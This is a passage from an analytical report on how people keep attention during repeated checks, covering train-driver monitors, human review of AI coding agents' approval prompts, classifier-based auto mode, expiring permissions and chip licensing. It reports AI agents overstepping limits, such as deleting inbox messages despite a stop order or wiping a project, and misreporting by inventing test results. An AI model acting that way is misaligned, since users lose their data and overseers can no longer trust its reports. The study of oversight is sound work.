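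Several cameras would reduce the problem but cost more. Dunn and colleagues also noted that workers may fear punishment if a camera records them breaking a rule, and that a worker who strongly objects could cover the lens. They concluded that neither system was ready for use on real trains. They didn't test whether a warning from either system would restore an engineer's attention.

*Multi-Sensor Vigilance Detection in Train Drivers*, by Bosch, Hoyer and colleagues, describes a 2025 simulator study involving the German Aerospace Center. Fourteen professional drivers sat through three automated drives, in which they only had to answer a vigilance device and sound the horn at objects on the track. During the second drive they also did a demanding 55-minute memory task meant to tire them. The researchers compared the third drive with the first on eight measures.

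Only heart-rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, changed significantly. Drivers missed more of the vigilance device's reminders in the third drive, and the effect was large but not statistically significant (p = 0.25). Missed reminders may still be a useful sign of fatigue, but the study had too few drivers to establish this.

Even the heart-rate result is hard to use. Bosch and colleagues expected variability to rise with fatigue. They report that every measure changed in the expected direction, but also that variability was lower in the third drive. Designers of a monitor would need to know whether a rise or a fall in variability indicates fatigue. Bosch and colleagues also compared averages for whole drives, whereas a monitor in a cab would have to assess one driver from a few minutes of data.

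The researchers repeated the experiment with six drivers in real-world conditions, which may help with the first problem. Neither their simulator study nor the American one followed drivers for months, so they can't show whether people would get used to the monitoring and ignore its warnings. A heart monitor also can't detect whether an alert driver is thinking about the train.

### How the remedies compare

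| Remedy | Failures it addresses | Longest test described here | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer that depends on looking | Confirmation without attention; simple forms of defeating | First trial with four students | Takes time, and wrong answers can cause false stops |
| Pointing and calling | Omission, if others are watching; confirmation without attention | About two months on a building site; two years of subway totals | Continued coaching |
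| Planted tests | Confirmation without attention; defeating by an automatic response | Four years at one airport | Many tests per person, and people may dismiss real faults as tests |
| Irregular timing | Confirmation without attention, if people answer in advance | Laboratory experiments | Interrupted work and less rest |
| Varied prompts | Confirmation without attention, if the prompt contains what needs checking | Three weeks | New designs |
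| Rotation and shorter watches | Omission and inattention late in a watch | Laboratory experiments | More staff and handovers |
| Second person | All four, if the two are independent | Single session in the laboratory; observation in a hospital | Twice the labour |
| Operator monitoring | Confirmation without attention, if the cause is drowsiness; defeating by a weight or relay | Single simulator sessions | Lost tracking, false stops and loss of privacy |

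Only the airport data track a remedy closely for several years, and they mainly show that screeners keep finding planted images. The subway totals count misplaced trains, which is a much less direct measure of attention. The tests of the other remedies were too short to show whether the benefit would last.

Planted tests could help settle this. If the gas plant introduced pointing and calling, it could measure the share of planted faults its operators noticed just after the change and again later. It would need about 80 planted faults in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that share from 80% to 60% at the usual 5% significance threshold. If faults were planted in 1% of hourly prompts, each period would last 11 months, which is far too long to catch a decline like the one on the Osaka building site. Planting them in 5% of prompts would shorten each period to less than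 ten weeks, but operators would then see a fault more than once a day, and the tests themselves might keep them attentive whether or not the pointing helped.

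## How people review the actions of AI agents

A coding agent works in a loop. A language model proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The program around the model, called the harness, carries out the action, refuses it or asks the user first, and then gives the model the result. A single task can take hundreds of actions.

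Approval prompts appear when an AI agent requests permission to act, rather than at fixed intervals, so they can't show whether somebody would answer an hourly prompt for a year. But users answer them many times a day, and the software can record every answer. This provides good data on whether people notice the rare request they should refuse, and on what they do when the requests become a nuisance.

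### What the prompts show and how users turn them off

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares the default settings of six coding agents. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot ask before changing a file in the user's project, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor change it without asking. Most harnesses decide whether to allow a shell command, block it or ask the user by comparing its text with a list of patterns.

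A user can read a command in full and still not know what it will do. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, most prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line, which gives the user less information than a plan or a preview of the changes would.

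A user who tires of the prompts can answer one with "don't ask again", write a rule that allows a type of command, or start the agent in a mode that skips permission checks. These permissions can be broader than they look. For example, a rule that allows the Python interpreter allows anything a Python script can do. Permissions can also last longer than the user expects. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) describes how Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, asks for permission to delete files. Despite the prompt's warning that starting a new task would remove the permission from the old one, the old task still had it if the user restarted it later.

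Some users simply tell the agent to ask before it acts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. In 28 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the harness dropped the user's instructions from the model's working text when it shortened a long session. An instruction to ask is therefore much weaker than a prompt that the harness enforces, especially in long sessions.

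### One dangerous command per session

In the most direct test of how well people review these prompts, 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a planted dangerous command. The testers worked in a special test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Approving the command did no harm, because the research vendor had changed only the text of the prompt.

Anthropic also gave the commands to the classifier behind *auto mode*, a setting in which a separate AI model approves or blocks risky actions. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic's totals are enough to calculate how the two sets of decisions overlap.

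| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the person and the classifier could each have stopped a command alone, together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The person adds very little because a second reviewer helps less when both tend to miss the same faults. People refused only 5% of the commands that the classifier let through, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

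Anthropic had a product change to justify, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment independently. Simon Willison, a developer who writes about AI agents, found it easy to believe that people tire of confirming, but noted that the classifier missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted more independent evidence for Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists instructions hidden in web pages and files.

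With this many testers, the 13.6% is accurate to about two percentage points either way, at least for people like them. The figure for developers at work is less certain. Somebody who approves a destructive command in a test environment has little to lose and may assume nothing there is valuable, while a developer connected to a company's live database has much more reason to read the prompt. But people are usually more careful when they know someone is evaluating them.

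The decline within sessions, from about 17% to about 5%, is less certain than the overall figure because Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when each tester saw the command. If it didn't, the later group may have contained more hasty testers, since people who approve quickly get through more prompts. Suppose careful testers refuse 20% of dangerous commands throughout a session and hasty testers refuse 5%. If four in five of the early group were careful and everyone in the later group was hasty, the rates would be 17% and 5% even though nobody's attention had declined.

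Fatigue during the session can't be the main explanation, because testers were already missing about 83% of the commands early on. The experiment can't show whether they were acting out of habit after years of clicking through dialog boxes, didn't understand the commands, or didn't care what happened to the test environment.

### What users do with their own prompts

Anthropic's usage data come from people doing their own work. Users approve 97% of single actions but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. This comparison is more informative than the 97% approval rate alone, because it shows that users don't accept everything the software puts in front of them.

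But people have more reasons to reject a plan than a single command. A user may reject a plan as a matter of taste, or because reading it prompts a better idea, while most shell commands are steps towards something the user already requested. The gap between 39% for plans and the 3% rejection rate for single actions could arise because people pay less attention to commands, because fewer commands are bad, or both.

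The figures on switching prompts off are easier to interpret. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule to allow shell commands in advance, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users have either used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, but this figure combines a drastic choice with a fairly ordinary one.

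Developers have much the same incentive to bypass permission prompts as workers have to bypass factory interlocks. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one developer said that being asked defeats the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Unlike a worker with a dummy key, a developer who bypasses the prompts may have replaced them with another safeguard. Some run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do only limited damage. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Anthropic's 25% does not separate these users from people who run an agent without such protection on their only copy of a project.

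### What developers say about their own care

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers thought was probably an underestimate because people were reporting on themselves. When asked how they handled permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default.

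In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who check the finished code may feel they have already covered the risk, but a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

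Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The link remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more freely. The survey was taken at one point in time, so it can't show whether developers heard of a problem before or after they began approving actions this way.

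People say they review riskier requests more closely. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 21% often let an agent read passwords or other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for access to the internet or outside services. This approach is sensible if dangerous requests look dangerous. But the survey answers are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's experiment, in which 86% of testers approved planted commands that were clearly dangerous. Either the testers were unusually careless or developers overestimate how well they pick out risky requests.

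Approval isn't wholly automatic, however. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people became significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent made a mistake. This is consistent with automation complacency, since people who relax when a system works should become stricter when it visibly fails. But this added caution doesn't protect against the first serious mistake or one the user never notices.

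### Requests in plain language

Yan's experiment is the closest independent comparison with Anthropic's, and its participants did much better. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other seven went beyond what the user had requested. One group of 34 had to allow or deny every action. They blocked about 60% of the out-of-scope actions, more than four times the rate among Anthropic's testers.

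Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language and gave the amount of money or the recipient. Seven of the 18 requests were out of scope, a much higher rate than one planted command in a long session, and people find targets more easily when they are common. The study took about 11 minutes, and participants had no other work to do.

The 34 people also seem to have thought about the requests, since 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Some of these approvals may not have been errors, because a person can reasonably welcome a useful action that nobody requested.

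In a second group, a model screened the actions first. It let through eight actions that were required and referred the other ten actions to the participant, including all seven that were out of scope. Participants approved 46% of the out-of-scope actions. The screening nearly halved the number of prompts, but there is no sign that participants judged the remaining ones more strictly.

A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved 67% of the out-of-scope requests that came back to them. Even counting the actions that their "never" rules blocked, the group stopped only about 40% of the out-of-scope actions. Yan recruited some of its members later, without random assignment, but the result suggests that people who write their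 own rules may not enforce them more strictly.

### Experienced users interrupt more often

Users can also supervise an agent by watching it work and stopping it when it goes wrong. Anthropic studied how this changes with experience, and The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces part of its account. Users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns (a turn is the work between two user messages), while more experienced users interrupted it in about 9%. The Decoder reports that, over the same range of experience, the share of sessions in which users approved everything automatically rose from about 20% to over 40%.

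Anthropic interprets this as users changing strategy, from approving each action in advance to stepping in when something needs correcting. If so, a user who switches off approval prompts may still be paying attention. An interruption is also better evidence of attention than an approval. Nothing prompts an interruption, so the user must have noticed something. Moving a locomotive's throttle is better evidence than pressing the alerter's button for the same reason.

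Experienced users may still watch less closely than the rise suggests, because an agent that never has to stop for approval can do more in each turn. For example, if a new user's turn contained 10 actions and an experienced user's contained 20, interrupting 5% and 9% of turns, respectively, would mean 5 and 4.5 interruptions per 1,000 actions. Users who reach hundreds of sessions also liked the product enough to stay, and they may have differed from the others from the start.

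Developers interrupt agents more often to correct misdirected work than to stop dangerous actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A developer watching for misdirected work might also catch a dangerous action, but a destructive command can finish before anyone reacts.

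### Reviewers of agents' code over seven months

Approving a command takes a second or two, but reviewing a pull request, a set of proposed changes to a project's code, takes longer and leaves comments that researchers can count. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. These people made 11,429 reviews over about seven months.

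The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. It rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, and over the same span comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest didn't change.

Yu and colleagues considered three possible explanations: reviewers had learned with good reason to trust the agents, their workload had grown, or they were approving by habit. The researchers favoured habit because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. They expected reviewers with well-founded trust to approve more often but inspect just as carefully.

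This argument isn't convincing, because comments are a poor measure of how carefully people inspect code. Reviewers comment mostly on what they want changed. If the agents' code improved, a reviewer who read every line would still approve more and comment less. The agents received updates during the period, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality.

In the same projects, approval of human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient towards everyone. But better code from agents could also explain the difference between agents and humans.

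The researchers also tried to separate the effect of each reviewer's experience from that of the passage of time, and attributed the rise to experience. The two effects are hard to separate because experience and time increase together for any one person, and the median reviewer made only 17 reviews. The estimated effect of time is −0.007. If this is the change in log-odds per day, as the description suggests, it adds up to about −1.2 over 178 days, enough to reduce an approval rate of 40% to about 16%.

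The median time from opening a pull request to its review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, most of which was presumably spent waiting. The data don't show how long reviewers spent reading, though overworked reviewers might well hurry once they got to a request.

More encouragingly, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests that projects accepted without any review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for human-written ones. This measures whether people skip review, while Yu and colleagues were trying to measure whether people confirm without paying attention. Both could be right, since a project can make sure that somebody reviews every change while the reviews become less thorough.

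### Reports of damaged files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents overwriting, deleting or leaking files, or being vulnerable to attacks that could make them do so. In 158 of the reports, someone had confirmed actual harm. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

The researchers counted user review as a cause in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent run with automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt had not shown what the command would do. A few involved both. Reports could have more than one cause, and the researchers also found a fault in the model in 168 reports and in the harness in 218.

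These counts can't show how much switching off the prompts adds to the danger. Users are likely to report a wiped drive, but unlikely to report that a prompt helped them prevent one. The 80 reports with automatic approval make up 28% of the total. If about a quarter of all sessions run without prompts, as Anthropic's usage data suggest for Claude Code, roughly a quarter of the reports would come from such sessions even if prompts prevented nothing. The reports cover 13 agents and an earlier period than the usage data, so the similarity between the two percentages may be a coincidence. A proper comparison would need the number of sessions with and without prompts, and a way to adjust for riskier work in one group.

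The reports are more useful for showing how things go wrong. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Factory workers do much the same when they bypass an interlock for one awkward task and leave it bypassed.

### Handing the decision to a classifier

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the mode works. The agent can read files, and edit files inside the project, without a check. For most other actions, a classifier first applies a fast filter, then reasons more slowly about anything the filter flags. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad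 decision.

In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier's block rate stayed the same regardless of session length. The classifier also spares users most of the interruptions that lead them to switch off the checks. In an earlier test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4%.

The classifier did worse on real cases. Anthropic collected 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier let 17% of them through. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found some of these actions because an employee had refused them at the approval prompt, so human review does catch some overreach in real work. But the collection leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed, so it is a poor basis for estimating how much people miss.

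The company also compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user did not explicitly request appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The difference is consistent with the classifier reducing harm but doesn't establish that it did.

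It is similarly hard to credit the classifier alone for the results of tests with hostile instructions. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the company's latest models with the permission checks bypassed, so the models themselves were resisting nearly all of them. The attacks were more successful against a rival company's agent, which also had an automated reviewer.

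### What a human approval was meant to establish

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR", for example, has not clearly agreed to a forced update that overwrites the project's shared history. The command alone doesn't show whether it is acceptable, because that depends on what the user wants. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) presents a test of how automated guards handle this problem, with four versions of each scenario that differ in what the user has authorised.

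When a person understands a request and approves it, the approval authorises the action. A classifier can only predict whether the person would have approved. For routine actions, a good prediction may protect the user better than a prompt that nobody reads. But even an accurate prediction can't replace the user's permission for an action that only the user has the right to decide, such as deleting a customer's records.

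A human approval also shows that somebody was at the keyboard, even if they weren't paying attention. In auto mode, a classifier approves actions instead, so an agent can work all night and leave a record of thousands of approved actions that nobody has seen. If a manager reads that record as evidence of human supervision, the classifier has the same effect as the automatic horn that kept resetting the alerter at Hoxie.

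In auto mode, Claude Code stops and asks the user after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. If it has no screen on which to ask, it ends the process. These prompts should be rarer than the old ones and more likely to matter, but Yan's second group approved nearly half of the out-of-scope requests that a model had picked out for them.

An automated reviewer may also depend on the agent's account of its work. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a feature in which a user sets a goal and an evaluator decides when the agent has met it. The evaluator can't run commands or read files, and judges only what appears in the conversation. A goal that requires certain tests to pass works well because the results appear in the conversation, but the agent could satisfy "finish the project" just by saying it had finished. In 11% of the damage reports that describe how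 the agent reacted, the agent gave a false account, such as invented test results. An evaluator that accepts the agent's word can miss such falsehoods, just as a supervisor can miss a false entry by reading a signed log without checking the door records.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and says the classifier can't simply replace careful human review. But it is hard to get careful review from someone who has already approved a hundred harmless requests. Zhong and colleagues propose replacing most prompts with a single review at the end. Their experimental filesystem holds back an agent's changes, shows the user which files they affect, and makes them permanent only if the user agrees. It still prompts the user before the agent reads a secret, because nobody can undo a leak.

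In 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and a user could still reject the changes in the other three. The final review would give users fewer decisions and better information for each one. But these tests measured only the software, and people who approve prompts without reading them may do the same with a list of changed files at the end of the day.

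## Periodic confirmation for AI systems that run for weeks or months

Suppose a company leaves an AI agent running for six months to match suppliers' invoices to orders and pay them. The agent performs the same permitted actions every day, so it may never trigger an approval prompt. To keep a person involved, the company has an employee review the agent's work every Monday and confirm that it may continue. This resembles the periodic confirmation at the gas plant, except that the system being checked can write its own reports.

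Some commercial software already includes parts of such a scheme. Most of the more ambitious versions exist only on paper.

### Permission that expires

Claude Code can repeat a prompt on a schedule, for example to check every few hours whether a software release has gone wrong. According to Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*, a recurring task expires seven days after it is created, when it runs one last time and deletes itself. This limits how long a forgotten task can keep running. A user who wants the task to continue for longer has to cancel it and create it again. In March 2026 the limit was three days, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic turns Claude Code into a background worker with local scheduled tasks*. With the longer limit, users can renew tasks less often, but a forgotten task can run for more than twice as long.

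The task stops if nobody renews it, just as a train stops if the driver doesn't respond. But renewal is weak evidence of attention, because users can recreate the task without looking at its results. Claude can also create these tasks itself, so a user could probably tell it to renew its own task every six days. Users who find the expiry a nuisance can move the task to a cloud routine, which Anthropic suggests for longer schedules. Cloud routines run without permission prompts.

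*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a more elaborate version called AgentBound, which has two levels of permission. The owner grants a long-term permission. For each run, the system loads the organisation's latest rules and then uses this permission to issue short-lived authority. The owner can withdraw the long-term permission but doesn't have to do anything between runs, so even many successful renewals would not be evidence that the owner remembered the agent existed.

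Permission can also depend on events instead of time. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) addresses the problem that the conditions that justified a permission may stop holding before the agent finishes its task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, recommends fresh approval when an agent gains a new tool or delegates work to another agent. For the invoice agent, a prompt when somebody connects it to a second bank account would probably be more useful than one on a Monday when nothing has changed. Such prompts would also be rarer, so the employee would be less likely to get into the habit of answering without thinking. But a gradual change, such as a supplier raising its prices a little every month, might never trigger a prompt, so a regular check would still be useful.

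*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends time limits for another reason. An agent can start other agents, which may keep running after somebody stops the first one. A time limit ends them even if nobody knows they are running.

Reid and colleagues also recommend scheduled human review, in which reviewers periodically take a sample of completed work and reconstruct what the agents did, why they did it and where a person could have intervened. The organisation then measures how accurate the reconstructions are and how long they take. A reconstruction should be much better evidence of attention than a click, because it is hard to reconstruct work without reading about it. But the process is slow, and the recommendation is not evidence that reviewers would keep doing it properly for a year.

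### Licences built into chips

A government could require confirmations from outside the company by building them into the chips that run AI systems. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes how this *offline licensing* could work:

1. When a chip starts up or uses up its allowance, it looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence is for this particular chip, that its number is higher than any the chip has used before, and that it carries the regulator's cryptographic signature.
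3. If the licence is valid, the chip records the number as used and adds the licence's allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

The example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in 6.8 days. Renewals might have to be less frequent in practice, because a chip needs tamper-resistant memory to record each licence it has used. Petrie suggests using spare fuses on the chip, which might provide only tens or hundreds of bits. With 100 bits and one bit per licence, a chip that had to last five years could use a new licence only every 18 days.

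The scheme lets a regulator withhold licences, either from a stolen chip, which would soon stop running, or from the whole industry to slow it down. But owners could stockpile licences. Someone with ten unused licences of the example size could keep a chip running for 68 days after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes making owners prove they have used their old licences before they get new ones.

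Owners would automate most of the reporting and licence entry to keep the scheme unobtrusive, so a renewed licence wouldn't show that anybody had recently thought about what the chip was doing. In one variant, a chip sends a request, which is immediately signed with the regulator's key if the chip is on an approved list. The renewal then shows only that nobody has removed the chip from the list.

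Later proposals change the hardware or the thing that needs a licence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* and three other papers from 2025 illustrate the range:

| Proposal | What the chip would need | What it would take to build |
|---|---|---|
| *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) | Up-to-date authorisation, checked separately by thousands of security blocks on each chip | A new generation of chips |
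| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) | A renewed computing budget, requested automatically or through people | New hardware, and probably regulation or a treaty |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) | A verifier's signature for each job | An estimated two to five years |
| *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) | A new licence after a set amount of work, or the chip shuts down or slows down | Chips that can enforce the licence |

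Approving each job comes closest to requiring attention, because the verifier has to decide whether the job follows the rules. Deciding this may be difficult without substantial access to the developer's algorithms, which companies are unlikely to share willingly.

These licensing schemes are all still proposals. Petrie hoped that, in the best case, a firmware version could reach chips within 12 months.

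The US Congress is considering a more modest measure, the Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The bill concerns where exported chips are, not whether anybody still approves of their use. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chip as possible methods. The American semiconductor industry's trade association called the requirements potentially infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but not in writing, that the company could meet them.

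Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that, in early December 2026, the last congressional leader whose consent the bill needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill before the measure could become law.

One objection to the bill also applies to the invoice agent. Rehman (2026), a non-lawyer, points out in the forum post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill allows "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice. A smuggler who knows when the inspector is coming can move the evidence, and anybody abusing the invoice agent would know to have everything in order on Monday.

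### How long a fault would go unnoticed

Suppose a fault in the invoice agent starts at a random time and lasts until somebody notices it. Checks come every *T* days, and each one catches the fault with probability *d*, independently of the others. The wait until the next check averages *T*/2. On average, 1/*d* − 1 checks then miss the fault before one catches it, and each miss adds another *T* days. The expected delay is therefore

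*T*/2 + *T*(1/*d* − 1) = *T*(1/*d* − 1/2).

For weekly checks, this gives:

| Chance of noticing the fault at each check | Expected delay | Chance that 13 checks in a row miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 days | 0% |
| 13.6% | 48 days | 15% |
| 5% | 137 days | 51% |

If the fault made the agent overpay by €2,000 a day, the average loss would be €7,000 with a reviewer who noticed every fault and about €96,000 with one who noticed 13.6% of them.

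The two lower detection rates come from the experiment on approval prompts and are only illustrative. Someone who sets aside an hour on Monday may do much better than a tester clicking through prompts, or may do worse if the fault is harder to see than a dangerous command. Nobody seems to have measured detection rates for weekly reviews of AI agents.

More frequent checks help unless each one becomes much less careful. At a detection rate of 13.6%, moving from weekly to daily checks cuts the expected delay from 48 days to just under seven days. If the extra work lowers the rate to 5%, the delay is still only 19.5 days. Daily checks lose their advantage when the rate falls below about 2%, roughly a seventh of the original rate.

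The assumption that checks are independent makes these figures too optimistic. A reviewer who missed a fault once will probably miss it again, because it looks the same and now seems normal. Habituation may lower the detection rate further over the months.

Faults also differ in how easy they are to notice. Suppose half of all faults each have a 25% chance of being noticed at each check, and the other half each have a 2.2% chance. The average is still 13.6%, but the expected delay rises from 48 days to 170, because the harder faults go unnoticed for most of a year. In the extreme case, reviewers would catch 13.6% of faults at the first check and never catch the others.

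### Harm that ends before the next check

The formula doesn't apply to a fault that ends within minutes or days. An incident that lasts three days has a 3 in 7 chance of overlapping with a weekly check. At a detection rate of 13.6%, weekly checks would catch about 6% of such incidents while they were happening.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how an attack could fall between weekly confirmations. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates it to 11–13 July, a Saturday to a Monday. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. If a confirmation had been due every Friday, one would have come the day before the attack began and the next four days after it ended, so even a perfectly attentive reviewer could not have stopped it at either check.

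The SIFA's designers could choose its interval according to how far a train travels before the brakes come on, but no single interval suits an AI agent, which can delete a database in seconds or pay the wrong supplier for months. An hourly prompt would come much too late to prevent the deletion and far more often than needed to catch the wrong payments.

Periodic confirmation therefore works better for slow or lasting harm, such as overpayments, a forgotten agent or a task that no longer has a purpose. For fast harm, the company needs limits that work without a person, such as a cap on daily payments.

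### False stops and a second person

Shorter intervals also create more chances to miss a confirmation for innocent reasons. If an employee misses 1% of daily confirmations and each miss stops the agent, the chance of at least one false stop in a year is 1 − 0.99<sup>365</sup>, or 97.4%, and the average is three or four a year. With weekly confirmations and the same miss rate, the chance of at least one is about 41%.

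The obvious remedy is to let either of two people confirm. If each misses 1% of confirmations independently, both will miss the same one once in 10,000 days on average, and the chance of a false stop in a year drops to 3.6%. But a single event, such as an office closure or a network fault, could stop both people from answering. If one miss in 20 had a shared cause like this, the chance would be about 19%.

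A bigger drawback is that one inattentive person can now keep the agent running. If one employee notices a fault and withholds the confirmation, the other may still give it without looking. The table compares four rules for daily confirmations, assuming that both people review the agent's work every day and that each notices a fault at 13.6% of checks.

| Rule | Chance of a false stop in a year | Expected delay before a fault stops the agent |
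|---|---|---|
| One person confirms | 97.4% | 6.9 days |
| Either of two people may confirm | 3.6% | 54 days |
| Both people must confirm | 99.9% | 3.4 days |
| Either may confirm, but an objection from either stops the agent | 3.6% | 3.4 days |

The last rule works best because it distinguishes an objection from silence. If one person is ill, a colleague can confirm, and either of them can stop the agent if they see a problem, even after the other has confirmed. The table somewhat overstates how well this rule works because it leaves out mistaken objections. In practice, each person may also leave the review to the other, as people often do when they share a check.

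### What should happen when nobody answers

Designers have at least five options for the default on silence.

| Default | Cost if nothing is wrong | Effect if something is wrong | Pressure to disable the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Lost work, and perhaps a half-finished task | Ends the harm, unless other agents keep running | Very strong if false stops are common |
| Pause | Delay | Halts the harm and preserves the agent's work for inspection | Strong if delays are expensive |
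| Restrict | Some work has to wait | Limits the harm to what the agent may still do | Moderate |
| Escalate | An interruption for somebody else | Lets the harm continue until that person acts | Moderate, and mostly on the person who gets the calls |
| Continue | Almost none | Lets the harm continue | Very little |

Stopping after a missed confirmation is the natural choice for a train or a press. It is less attractive for an agent halfway through moving a company's records between databases, because half-moved records may be worse than either the old or the new arrangement. Stopping an agent that keeps a hospital's deliveries running could cause harm, much as it would on an airliner. The best default can also depend on the scheme's purpose. With the missile crews' hold-off timer, for example, a crew's silence lets somebody else take over.

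Whether to stop the agent after a missed confirmation depends on how often a missed confirmation means something is wrong. Suppose one in 200 is due to a real problem and each stop costs the company €20,000. The 199 false stops for every real problem would cost €3.98 million, so stopping is worthwhile only if it prevents nearly €4 million of harm, on average, each time there is a real problem. If the company instead let the agent prepare payments but not send them, at a cost of €1,000 each time, the threshold would fall to about €200,000. The restriction would have to prevent the same harm, though, and it might prevent overpayments but not a leak of suppliers' bank details.

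If stops are expensive, stopping the system whenever a confirmation is missed also gives people a reason to bypass the check, as with factory interlocks. Three or four false stops a year at €20,000 each would cost €60,000 to €80,000, and an employee could spend a few minutes writing a script to press the button. The chance that someone will do this is hard to estimate, but it makes stopping by default less safe than it appears.

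At the other extreme, continuing after a missed confirmation gives nobody much reason to cheat, but it also gives them little reason to answer.

Combining the defaults in stages avoids some of these problems. The invoice agent could stop sending payments when the deadline passes, alert a second employee an hour later, and shut down only if nobody has answered by the next day. If the second employee answers nine in ten of these alerts, the chance of at least one full shutdown in a year falls from 97.4% to 31%. The agent can do only limited damage in the meantime, and most missed confirmations delay payments by only an hour or two.

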